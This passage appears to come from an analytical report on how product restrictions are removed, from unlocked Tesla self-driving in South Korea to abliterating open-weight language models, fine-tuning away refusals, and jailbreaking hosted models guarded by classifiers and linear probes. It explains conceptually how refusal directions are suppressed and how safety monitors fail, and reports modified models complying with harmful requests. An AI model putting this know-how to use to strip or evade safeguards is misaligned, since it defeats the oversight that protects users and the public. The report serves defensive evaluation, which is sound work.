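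Tesla Korea did not apply for an exemption until 22 October, five days before the police announcement. It sent two pages of technical description and three cover pages from the Dutch approval. On 20 November the ministry returned the application as incomplete and gave Tesla 15 days to add material, which the company intends to do, according to SBS's *"서류 부실" 국토부 FSD 퇴짜 놓자*, although *Korean authority rejects request for full self-driving for China-made Teslas* (Nam, 2026) describes the response as a rejection. The ministry also has to decide whether the exemption, which so far has covered only physical devices, can apply to a software update.

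### How well the lock has held

By the parliamentary hearing on 8 October, the authorities knew of 93 cars with unlocked FSD, all of which Tesla had blocked through software updates. South Korea had 183,407 Chinese-built Model 3s and Model Ys at the time, so the known cases were about one car in 2,000. If the April count of 85 measured the same thing, the total had risen by only eight since then.

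These figures suggest that remote enforcement works, but they count only detected cars. Owners were teaching one another how to avoid leaving records, and those who succeeded would be missing from the total. The sharp fall in attempts during April could likewise mean that owners gave up or that they got better at hiding. Roadside checks on a random sample of Chinese-built Teslas would help to show which explanation is right.

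There is even less evidence of harm. Neither the police announcement nor the ministry's accident data identifies a crash involving an unlocked car. Segye Ilbo found two crashes in South Korea with FSD switched on, but did not report that either car was unlocked. In one, a car moving at 3.9 km/h scraped a wall and needed repairs costing almost 7 million won, about $5,000. In the other, a driver pressed the accelerator and the car bumped something at 2 km/h and needed a new number plate.

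The lack of known crashes is only weak evidence that unlocked cars are safe. About 22,000 cars were using FSD legally in September. If two crashes are typical for that many cars, we would expect about 0.01 crashes among 93 similar cars. Even if unlocked cars crashed ten times as often, there would probably be no crashes among them. The two known cases were also discovered because the cars went to Tesla service centres, which people with illegal devices have good reason to avoid.

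The police say they confirmed that unlocked FSD may misread driving conditions or act against the driver's intentions, but press accounts of their statement describe no test. FSD can also misread the road in cars that have not been unlocked. American regulators are investigating nine reported failures, one reportedly fatal, in the United States, where the system is legal. To show that unlocking adds to the danger, investigators would need to compare a Chinese-built Tesla running FSD through one of these devices with an American-built one running it normally. The unlocked car might be more dangerous because the device's false signals interfere with something else on the car's network, or because Tesla has not tuned the software for that version of the car.

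## Judging refusal training in open-weight models

Tesla could block the 93 unlocked cars in South Korea because each car still sent data to the company. But once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't see how they use it or make them install an update, so restrictions depend almost entirely on the refusal training inside the weights. In May 2026 the Financial Times undid that training in one of Meta's models in less than ten minutes, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

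### Why refusal training can be undone

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place and seems to be a small change compared with pretraining, since it can be reversed quickly and for little money. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200, using 2024 technology. Another team needed about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Meta's Llama 2 answer nearly every unsafe request it had refused.

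Both teams used fine-tuning, which works because examples of answering can undo the effect of earlier examples of declining.

Abliteration changes a model's weights to suppress a pattern linked to refusal. The pattern occurs in the long lists of numbers the model produces while processing a request, and researchers can treat it as a direction in a space with very many dimensions. A 2024 paper cited in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that a single direction mediates refusal. Roughly speaking, the model declines when the pattern is strong and answers when it is weak. Most of the model's knowledge survives abliteration because it doesn't depend on this pattern.

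Users can run an open-weight model without a separate filter, and 10a Labs, an AI security company, describes techniques that all target the refusals trained into the weights.

Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, notes that the developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, as the developer of a hosted model can. The developer can only publish a safer version, and people who want answers to dangerous questions have no reason to switch to it.

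### The Financial Times test

Until November 2025, removing refusals took working knowledge of a model's internals, according to 10a Labs. Heretic, a free program by the German developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, then automated abliteration.

The Financial Times tested the program with Alice, another AI security company. The program removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 without specialist hardware, and the modified model answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details. These examples don't establish how often the modified models answer dangerous questions or whether their answers are correct. The test is much better evidence that removing the safeguards took little effort.

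Google told the newspaper that abliteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its models before release. Meta declined to comment. Weidmann claimed that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told the American broadcaster NPR that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now remove a model's refusal training, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Alice tests models' safety for developers, so it benefits from concern about the problem, but 10a Labs' counts also suggest that removal has become easier. Modifiers published about 89 newly altered models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of accounts producing them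 grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

Heretic probably doesn't explain the entire increase. It accounted for a little over half of the new models, and the rest, about 155 a month, still came to well above the earlier average. Some of those may also have been made with Heretic, because about a fifth of all the altered models in the study had no label showing how their makers had changed them.

### What removal costs in quality

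Removing a model's refusals does not teach it anything new. A model that reasoned poorly about chemistry before the change will still reason poorly afterwards, but it will answer questions it used to refuse. Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which researchers had an uncensored model write basic malware, then refined the malware with a more capable model that still had its safeguards.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested whether abliteration improves ability and found no gain. The study gave original and abliterated versions of Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen the same evidence about a market and had them bet on its direction. Every version did about as well as a coin toss. The abliterated versions bet on a rise 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often, which made them look skilful in rising markets and unskilled in falling ones.

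Removal also changed how the models expressed themselves. When the researchers had them criticise their own answers, the abliterated versions used fewer words of doubt, although their positions were just as stable when the researchers repeated the question. Gemma became less confident and Qwen more confident, so the side effects for a third model are hard to predict. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some abliterated models he had seen were cheerfully encouraging about building a bomb.

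The fairest way to judge a modified model's ordinary abilities is to compare it with its own original. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which found that newer models aren't uniformly better at resisting the removal of refusals, does this on five standard tests. It also measures how far each modified model's responses to harmless prompts drift from the original's. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) tests knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. It explains that mathematics is especially likely to suffer because a slight disturbance early in a multi-step problem can make the final answer wrong.

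Modified models seem to break down rarely. In Sokhansanj's tests, 0.6% of their responses were errors and another 2.6% were nonsense, such as endlessly repeated words, while the unmodified models produced no errors. Sokhansanj concludes that a modifier can remove safeguards without making a model less capable, and cites earlier research that found no substantial loss on general tasks. The new tests only partly support that conclusion, because all 50 prompts were unsafe requests. They could show that a model had stopped making sense, but not that it had become slightly worse at arithmetic.

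Anyone who tests a downloaded copy also has to separate the effects of removing refusals from the effects of how the model was packaged. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* describes two findings that looked publishable but turned out to have other causes. One came from a difference in how the models had been compressed, and the other from an outdated template for formatting conversations.

### How often modified models answer unsafe requests

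Sokhansanj's study is the main source for how often these models comply. It collected records of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) up to 9 September 2025. It then tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on requests about topics such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulations. Most of the requests were plain, without the tricks people use to jailbreak hosted models.

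On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. These figures are from the peer-reviewed version of Sokhansanj's paper, published in October 2025. The September preprint reported 74.1% and 18.8%, and 10a Labs still quotes the 74.1%.

OpenAI's GPT-5 classified the responses. In a sample of 300, its judgements on whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time, so the automatic scoring is unlikely to have distorted the result much. A second human rater would have made the check stronger, because people can disagree about whether an evasive answer counts as partial compliance.

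The two averages show only roughly what removal does, because some of the 20 modified models weren't made from any of the five unmodified ones. One of the five, a DeepSeek version of Qwen, already complied with 39% of requests. Without it, the unmodified average falls to about 14%. The effect also varied by subject. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, including help with fraud, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, while compliance with requests for biased content rose least.

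Model size had no consistent effect on how often modified models complied. Some with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion, so a person with a modest computer can run a model that refuses as rarely as a much larger one. Compliance rates don't measure the quality of answers, which is usually better in larger models.

The 20 models are about 0.2% of the 8,608 repositories. Sokhansanj chose them to cover the main model families and favoured larger and newer models within each family. The 80% figure is therefore good evidence that removal often works, but it's not a reliable average for everything on Hugging Face.

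### How many modified models there are

Published counts range from about 3,500 to over 11,000, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | Date of the count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | Repositories on Hugging Face with labels that suggest weakened safeguards | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Original uncensored models on Hugging Face | 3,471 |
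| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Compressed copies of uncensored models on Hugging Face | 8,164 |
| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with Heretic | Over 3,500 |
| WXXI News | 2026 | Abliterated models that Hugging Face lists | Over 6,000 |

Sokhansanj searched for words in repositories' names, labels and descriptions. The search terms included "role-play", which can describe a model for interactive fiction whose maker did not change its refusals. Sokhansanj then filtered out other kinds of AI model, but not language models that merely had a suggestive label, so 8,608 is probably too high a count of models whose makers deliberately removed refusals.

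For a study published in September 2026, 10a Labs collected 17,727 candidate repositories dating from January 2024 or later and used GPT-5 to sort them. GPT-5 classified 30.3% as irrelevant and divided most of the rest into original uncensored models and compressed copies. This is a better way to separate originals from copies, but nobody checked the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The study also covers only public models on Hugging Face and would miss those on Chinese platforms or private servers.

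NPR counted over 6,000 models with restrictions removed, compared with about 600 in 2024. The count covers only one removal method and doesn't show how many of the models are copies of one another. Even so, a tenfold rise in about two years is too large for labelling alone to explain.

10a Labs misdescribes the earlier study when it writes that the top 5% of producers account for 60% of the uncensored models. Sokhansanj's 60% refers to downloads. The "5%" is also doubtful, because it appears in Sokhansanj's abstract, but the detailed results give 60.6% of downloads to the top *five* accounts. The top 20, about 1.5% of the 1,303 accounts in the study, had 85.8% of downloads and 54% of repositories.

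These numbers are small compared with the rest of Hugging Face, which had over two million models when Sokhansanj collected the data. All the modified models together had 43.1 million recorded downloads, while a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

### Why deleting the original achieves little

10a Labs' study found an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original model. Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight less precisely so that the model takes up less memory and can run on an ordinary computer. Without it, many people who wanted a modified model would lack the hardware to run it.

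The people who remove refusals usually don't make these copies. Only 24% of the accounts that produced uncensored models also redistributed them, and 61% of producers published just one such model. Redistributors take models from public pages, often at users' request, and publish them in several formats under their own accounts. Copies also appear in other collections, notably that of Ollama, a service for downloading and running models locally.

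10a Labs concludes that deleting the original removes its author's page but hardly affects the supply. A host would have to find every copy, and another platform might still have one. The company calls this structural persistence.

The argument is sound for popular models but weaker for the rest, because many originals may have no copies even though the average is 2.4 per original. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other accounts, and without that producer the average falls to about 1.9. Deleting a model that has no public copies prevents new downloads unless someone who already has the file uploads it again.

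10a Labs acknowledges that redistribution also has a weak point. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a host that closed them would disrupt far more of the supply than one that pursued hundreds of small producers. One of the three has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says that further copies of these models remain elsewhere but doesn't say how many, so it's unclear from this case how much a large deletion achieves.

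It is also unclear how much people use the compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which suggests that many are hardly used. But the download figure relies on incomplete labels and leaves out downloads from Ollama. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

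The timing of those projects supports the view that convenience matters more than the number of original modified models. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, when Ollama was becoming easier to use. A developer checking whether a modified model has spread should therefore look for compressed copies where people download ready-to-run models, as well as for the original.

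### What 13 million downloads mean

Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. That is an average of about 3,700 downloads per model. Both totals come from Weidmann, who had an interest in showing that his program was popular.

10a Labs' data allow a partial check on the number of models. At 338 a month, modifiers published about 1,500 originals between Heretic's release and early March 2026, roughly half of them with Heretic. Output would have had to rise very sharply to reach 3,500 by May. More likely, Weidmann also counted repackaged copies or models that 10a Labs' search had missed. If he included copies, the average of 3,700 is per published version, and the total for a distinct model would be higher.

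The 13 million figure counts downloads, not people. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the platform counts requests to its servers for certain files. Its *Publisher Analytics* states that the figures are not adjusted for repeat downloads by the same user. Someone who tries ten modified models adds ten to the total. Someone who rents a fresh cloud computer for each session may add one every time, because each new machine has to download the model again.

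The total doesn't include people who use a model someone else downloaded. One person can download a model and share it with friends, or run it behind a chatbot with thousands of users. The number of people who have used a Heretic model could therefore be well below 13 million or, less probably, above it.

The average also describes a typical model poorly. If downloads of Heretic models are as concentrated as those in Sokhansanj's study, a few popular models account for most of the 13 million, and the typical model has far fewer than 3,700. A developer would learn more from the download history of modified versions of its own model than from an average across all Heretic models.

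Weidmann's last post on GitHub is from 28 November 2026, and he died that weekend, according to The Free Press Journal. His program, Heretic, is open source, so others can still use and adapt it, and models already made with it are unaffected. Earlier in the year he had been working to keep the program available even if platforms took down abliterated models. If nobody maintains Heretic, future models with different internal designs may keep their refusals for longer than the 90 minutes he claimed for Gemma 4.

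## Judging safeguards on hosted models

Heretic can only edit weights that its user has a copy of. Users of a hosted model have no copy, so anyone who wants a forbidden answer has to find a request that gets past the safeguards. Testers still manage this, but the effort varies. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, an expert needed ten minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours for another system released six months later.

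### What the provider controls

The provider of a hosted model can screen requests and answers with classifiers, which are usually smaller AI models trained to recognise forbidden content. When someone finds a weakness, the provider can correct it for all users at once. It can also look for people who keep seeking forbidden answers and limit or close their accounts. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring, promises at least six months' notice for most models but allows faster withdrawal for safety reasons.

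The four questions therefore have different answers for a hosted model than for an open-weight one. The model's learned behaviour and software on the server enforce the restrictions, and ordinary users can't alter either. One person can still package a jailbreak for others, since a prompt is even easier to copy than a model, but every copy stops working once the provider closes the weakness. The provider also has a good chance of detecting the jailbreak, because people have to send it to the provider's servers to use it. So a jailbreak of a hosted model is normally a bypass that the provider can close.

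The UK AI Security Institute reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses, and that its work with developers has led to fixes.

Closing a jailbreak doesn't take back the answers people already have, though. Someone who has saved instructions for a weapon keeps them, whereas a driver with an unlocked car loses Full Self-Driving when Tesla switches it off. For the most dangerous subjects, the provider has to stop the answer while the model is producing it. Closing the account afterwards helps only if the person needs more answers and can't easily open another.

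### How the classifiers work

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The company starts with a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list permits subjects such as school chemistry and forbids subjects such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes many example requests and answers from this list, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. Without the permitted examples, the classifiers would refuse too many harmless requests.

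One classifier checks the request. A second scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if the score gets too high. Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the list and retraining the classifiers, without retraining the main model.

### Anthropic's own tests

In automated tests, adding the classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts the model refused from 14% to over 95%. The classifiers also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

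Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. Their goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most forbidden requests in a subject. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to build a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

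The two results are for different systems, so they can't be combined. The prototype that withstood the human testers refused far more ordinary requests than the later version, and the later version's 95% figure comes only from automated tests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has since reported human tests of a more usable system with the same design. Testers found four universal jailbreaks, which they estimated took an average of 27 hours each. Anthropic then replaced the two separate classifiers with one that judges each answer together with the request. This worked better but used more compute, so the next version ran a less compute-intensive check on every exchange and sent only suspicious ones to the combined classifier.

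In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which takes little compute because it is a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces while answering. Anthropic ran this version alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

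| System | Test attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks found in the main tests | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check, then full classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
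| Linear probe, then full classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In these tests, a weakness counted as high-risk if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to work on all eight.

The cost saving is the most convincing result. If the first design in the table cost about as much as the 2025 system, the final version adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. A provider can hardly reject classifiers like these as too expensive to run, although it would still have to pay to develop and test them.

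The gain in security is less certain, because the last row depends on a single discovery. At the first system's rate, testers would have found on average three or four high-risk weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries were independent, they would have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards during the series. The zeros in the table need similar care, because experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

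Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% their table gives for the older design. They compare it with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which makes the improvement look almost eightfold but isn't a like-for-like comparison. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two before it. Some of the refusals are presumably correct, so the rate of wrong refusals should be lower than 0.05%. Wrong refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly among users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so a working chemist may be refused far more often than the average of one request in 2,000.

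Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a difficult science test, but it scored 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with another. Abliteration usually reduces an open-weight model's performance much less. But the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce performance less, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

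### Tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The increase in the time needed to find a jailbreak, from ten minutes to seven hours, is real progress, but it comes from comparing two systems on biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. The institute often found it much easier to get past the same model's safeguards on other subjects. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

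More capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute thinks the developer's effort matters most, so a new model needs its own tests even if its predecessor did well.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four newer models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts built from known types of attack, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

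The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the subjects tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI used a representative set of known attacks, while the institute's experts sometimes develop new ones, so these results don't show that the two strongest models would withstand attacks by those experts. FAR.AI also based its prices on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The prices are therefore more useful for comparing providers than for predicting what a determined attacker would pay.

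One provider's safeguards have a limited effect, because someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok or download a modified open-weight model. A strong safeguard still prevents the provider's own model from helping, which matters most when that model can do something its competitors can't. The UK AI Security Institute similarly argues that good safeguards on the most capable systems can delay widespread misuse while governments and other defenders prepare.

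### What a low success rate guarantees

If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others, an attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded at least once after 14 attempts. After 50, the chance is about 92%. If an attempt takes seconds and costs almost nothing, a 95% refusal rate offers little protection against a patient attacker.

Figures from developers show the same effect. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that attackers using prompt injection, a type of malicious input, succeeded about half the time when allowed ten attempts. On the same simple assumption, a success rate of under 7% per attempt would be enough.

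Real attempts aren't independent. If the safeguards block a prompt once, they will probably block a near-copy too, so the chance of success may grow more slowly than calculated. But once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, the average success rate of earlier attempts no longer matters, because the attacker can reuse the jailbreak until the provider notices.

The provider can also make repeated attempts harder. Anthropic invited its testers to keep attacking, whereas a real attacker who sends thousands of suspicious requests risks losing the account. The published hours may therefore understate how hard an attack is when the provider monitors accounts well. They may also overstate it, because a well-funded attacker can automate the work and spread it over many accounts. To interpret a success rate, readers need to know how many attempts someone can make before the provider reacts, which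 the tests described here don't measure.

Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have little systematic data on how well safeguards work outside tests, partly because developers change their models quickly.

### Fine-tuning services

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, for instance so that it answers in a company's own style. The training changes how the customer's version behaves in every later conversation. If the training weakens the model's refusals, it counts as a removal of restrictions, even though the customer never has a copy of the model.

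For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's service and their own copy of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Ten harmful examples overrode many of the OpenAI model's safeguards, at a cost of about 20 cents, according to Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), an article by one of the researchers. Training on common, harmless data also weakened refusals, though less.

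According to the article, a closed model with a fine-tuning service has a risk profile closer to that of an open model. Removing the safeguards did take little effort, but the provider still has more control afterwards than the developer of an open model would. It can screen the customised model's answers, delete that version or close the account, and the customer has no model file to share.

Screening the training examples is an obvious precaution, but it can't catch harmless examples that weaken the model's safeguards. The provider also has to test the finished model with requests it should refuse. Bengio and colleagues describe how training a model for one harmful purpose can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, so the tests have to cover more than the subject of the customer's data. Screening the answers is a useful second layer, but Anthropic's published results are for its own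 standard models. A linear probe depends on the model's internal activity, which fine-tuning changes, so the provider would need to check that the probe still works on each customised version.

There is less recent evidence on fine-tuning services than on jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute warns that these services may introduce weaknesses that are hard to mitigate, but it doesn't say how often providers' screening fails.

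OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used it have been unable to start, and existing customers can't create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no safety reason, so the closure isn't evidence that it found the risk unmanageable. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they came from. OpenAI has scheduled the customised versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026, including any whose refusals customers had weakened, whereas Meta can't shut down altered copies of Llama 2.

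## Estimating who will remove a restriction and why

The importance of altered copies of a model staying in circulation depends on who wants them. If few people want the blocked function, a restriction may work well enough even if it takes only ten minutes to remove. But an army that wants a restriction gone may remove it even if doing so takes months.

### Motives

Most people who modify cars and drones want something the product can already do. Some Korean Tesla owners had paid for Full Self-Driving and couldn't use it, while others apparently hoped to use it without paying. Official approval of the feature would satisfy the first group, but the second would still have a reason to unlock the car.

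Users with a military need are harder to deter. The risk of losing the warranty won't stop a soldier who relies on the 1001 firmware to hide his position from enemy artillery.

Some people remove restrictions to look for flaws, as the Bochum researchers did with DJI's drones. With language models, it is hard to tell security testing from attack, because a tester and a criminal may ask for the same code. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators among the 1,643 software projects that used or recommended uncensored models. Bengio and colleagues write that malicious actors may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

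Some people also remove restrictions because refusals irritate them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched the descriptions of 11,598 models they had classified as uncensored. They found 807 for unrestricted coding and 390 for medical advice or anatomy, subjects on which ordinary models are more likely to refuse. The counts show that modifiers expected refusals to hinder such work, but not how many of those refusals were mistaken.

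Sexual content was far more common. The descriptions of 3,446 models mentioned adult role-play and 2,369 mentioned adult storytelling, with some overlap. Lin and colleagues list these among "malicious functionalities", although erotic fiction about adults is legal in many countries. Their totals are therefore better evidence of what people want from uncensored models than of crime.

Running a model on one's own computer protects privacy whether or not its refusals are removed, so privacy alone doesn't explain why anyone would remove them. It matters more to people who want answers that a hosted model would refuse, because the provider might keep a record of the request. Neither study surveyed users, so there is no estimate of how many have this motive.

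People can also remove restrictions to make money, as the Russian company selling drone modifications did in 2017. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to 144 AI models, including mainstream ones. The company commissioned an uncensored model from an established modifier and now charges developers to use its uncensored products. Lin and colleagues examined 52 web services built on uncensored models and found that 37 charged their users. One erotic role-play service had over 14,000 active users and subscriptions from $19.99 a month, but the researchers found only 183 accounts that reported paying, which they treat as a minimum. At the lowest price, those accounts would bring in less than $3,700 a month, so the evidence that such services earn a lot is weak.

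### Developers, distributors and users

Very few people need to work out for themselves how to remove a restriction. Lin and colleagues found 548 abliterated models. The makers of 180 of them named the script they had used, and between them they had used just six scripts.

The next group is larger and needs less skill. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original uncensored model, but many of these people used someone else's method. Nearly half of Heretic's users published only one model with it. At least 1,011 accounts redistributed compressed copies.

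Some distributors have no particular interest in removing restrictions. One of the three largest is a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and 10a Labs counted 364 of these as copies of uncensored models. But another of the three chose models whose names or labels suggested they were uncensored. Smaller hosting platforms also copy models from Hugging Face to fill out their own collections. Lin and colleagues found a third of the 11,598 models they studied on at least one of five other platforms.

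People who use a modified model may never handle the model file themselves. In 10a Labs' data, 110 software projects mentioned Telegram, where users can message an uncensored model as they would any other contact. Similarly, soldiers leave installing the 1001 drone firmware to service centres, and most drivers with unlocked Teslas presumably bought a device to unlock them.

A maker needs to estimate two things. The first is whether anyone capable of developing a way to remove the restriction has a reason to do so, since a handful of people is enough to develop one. The second is how many others would use that method once it was cheap and easy. Surveying ordinary customers helps with the second estimate but not much with the first.

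### A break-even rule for owners

For the many who merely use a removal, a simple calculation gives a starting point. Let *v* be what the function is worth to the owner, *c* the cost of the removal, *p* the chance of being caught and *F* the fine. The owner pays *c* in every case. An owner who escapes detection keeps the function, while one who is caught loses it and pays the fine as well. On average, removal pays if

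*v* − *c* > *p*(*F* + *v*)

or, rearranged, if *p* is below (*v* − *c*) / (*F* + *v*).

Suppose the function is worth $6,000, the removal costs $600 and the fine is $15,000. The owner gains on average if the chance of being caught is below 5,400 / 21,000, or about 0.26.

These illustrative figures are close to what some South Korean owners paid for Full Self-Driving, the usual price of an unlocking device and the maximum fine there. The purchase price is only a rough guide to *v*, because someone who has already paid can't get the money back by leaving the car locked. For them, *v* depends on how much they would enjoy using the system now. A court might also impose much less than the maximum fine.

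| Assumption changed | Break-even chance of being caught |
|---|---|
| None | 0.26 |
| The device costs $20 | 0.28 |
| The function is worth $2,000 to the owner | 0.08 |
| The fine is $3,000 | 0.60 |
| There is no fine, and the owner only loses the function | 0.90 |
| The owner gets half the function's value before being caught | 0.30 |

The fine matters much more here than the price of the device. Making the device thirty times as expensive lowers the break-even chance of being caught by only about 0.03. If the only penalty were losing the function, however, an owner with an 85% chance of being caught would still gain on average by removing the restriction.

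Nobody knows the real chance of being caught in South Korea, because there is no figure for all unlocked cars, only for the 93 that Tesla blocked. If the total was above about 360, Tesla had caught fewer than 26%, and on these figures unlocking was financially worthwhile on average. That assumes every owner who is caught pays the maximum fine, which is far from certain.

The rule leaves out a good deal. In South Korea the penalty can also be prison, which many people would consider worse than any fine. A crash could cost far more than $15,000, or kill someone. Some owners would leave the restriction alone because they think removing it is wrong. Others don't know *p* and may guess badly, especially if they rely on a forum where people who were caught have stopped posting. The rule also treats a small chance of a large loss as equal to its average cost, though many people would pay more than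 that to avoid the risk.

For a drone that stays offline, *p* may be close to zero, so the owner only has to decide whether the function is worth the price of the modification. For a downloaded model, *c* is close to zero as well, so anyone who wants the refused answers gains by using a modified copy. The main limit on how many people do this is that most seldom want those answers.

### What the 2025 cybercrime study counted

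Lin and colleagues wanted to find uncensored models without installing and testing each one. They collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of well-known models. They then mapped how the models were related, for instance which ones came from the same original model or training data. They trained a classifier on models and datasets they had already labelled, and it used these relationships to label the rest. A model with an uninformative description could still count as uncensored if its maker had trained it on a dataset of harmful answers.

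The classifier labelled 11,598 models as uncensored, about 68% of the 17,104 that the researchers had collected. The paper describes the uncensored models as discovered "from over 700K LLMs", but that figure is the number of models on all of Hugging Face in June 2024, most of which were never classified. Because the researchers had searched specifically for uncensored models, the 68% can't be used to estimate how common they are on Hugging Face.

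About three quarters of the 11,598 were compressed copies. Of the rest, 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning, 744 from merging models and 548 from abliteration. The ratio of compressed copies to the others was about 3 to 1, close to the 2.4 to 1 that 10a Labs later found with a different method.

To check the labels, the researchers gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 of the models classed as uncensored and 22 of those classed as censored. The uncensored models answered 69% of the prompts, and the censored models answered 23%. The researchers counted any reply that contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases as an answer, so a useless reply could count. But two other AI models also rated the uncensored models' replies as much more harmful, so it is unlikely that most of those replies were empty.

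The average of 15,461 downloads per model is misleading because the ten most popular models account for nearly half of all the downloads. Without those ten, the average falls to about 8,100. Only 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. The totals also don't measure how many people chose a model because someone had removed its restrictions, since Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, even if it never had any. Their most downloaded example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is an original release with no moderation of its own, and it had almost 20 million downloads.

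### Evidence of criminal use

The same researchers looked for criminal use in three places, including the 52 web services. Ten of these services offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 37 offered adult role-play. Most of the 52 also offered ordinary or closed models such as GPT-4o, so it is often unclear which model customers used for which purpose.

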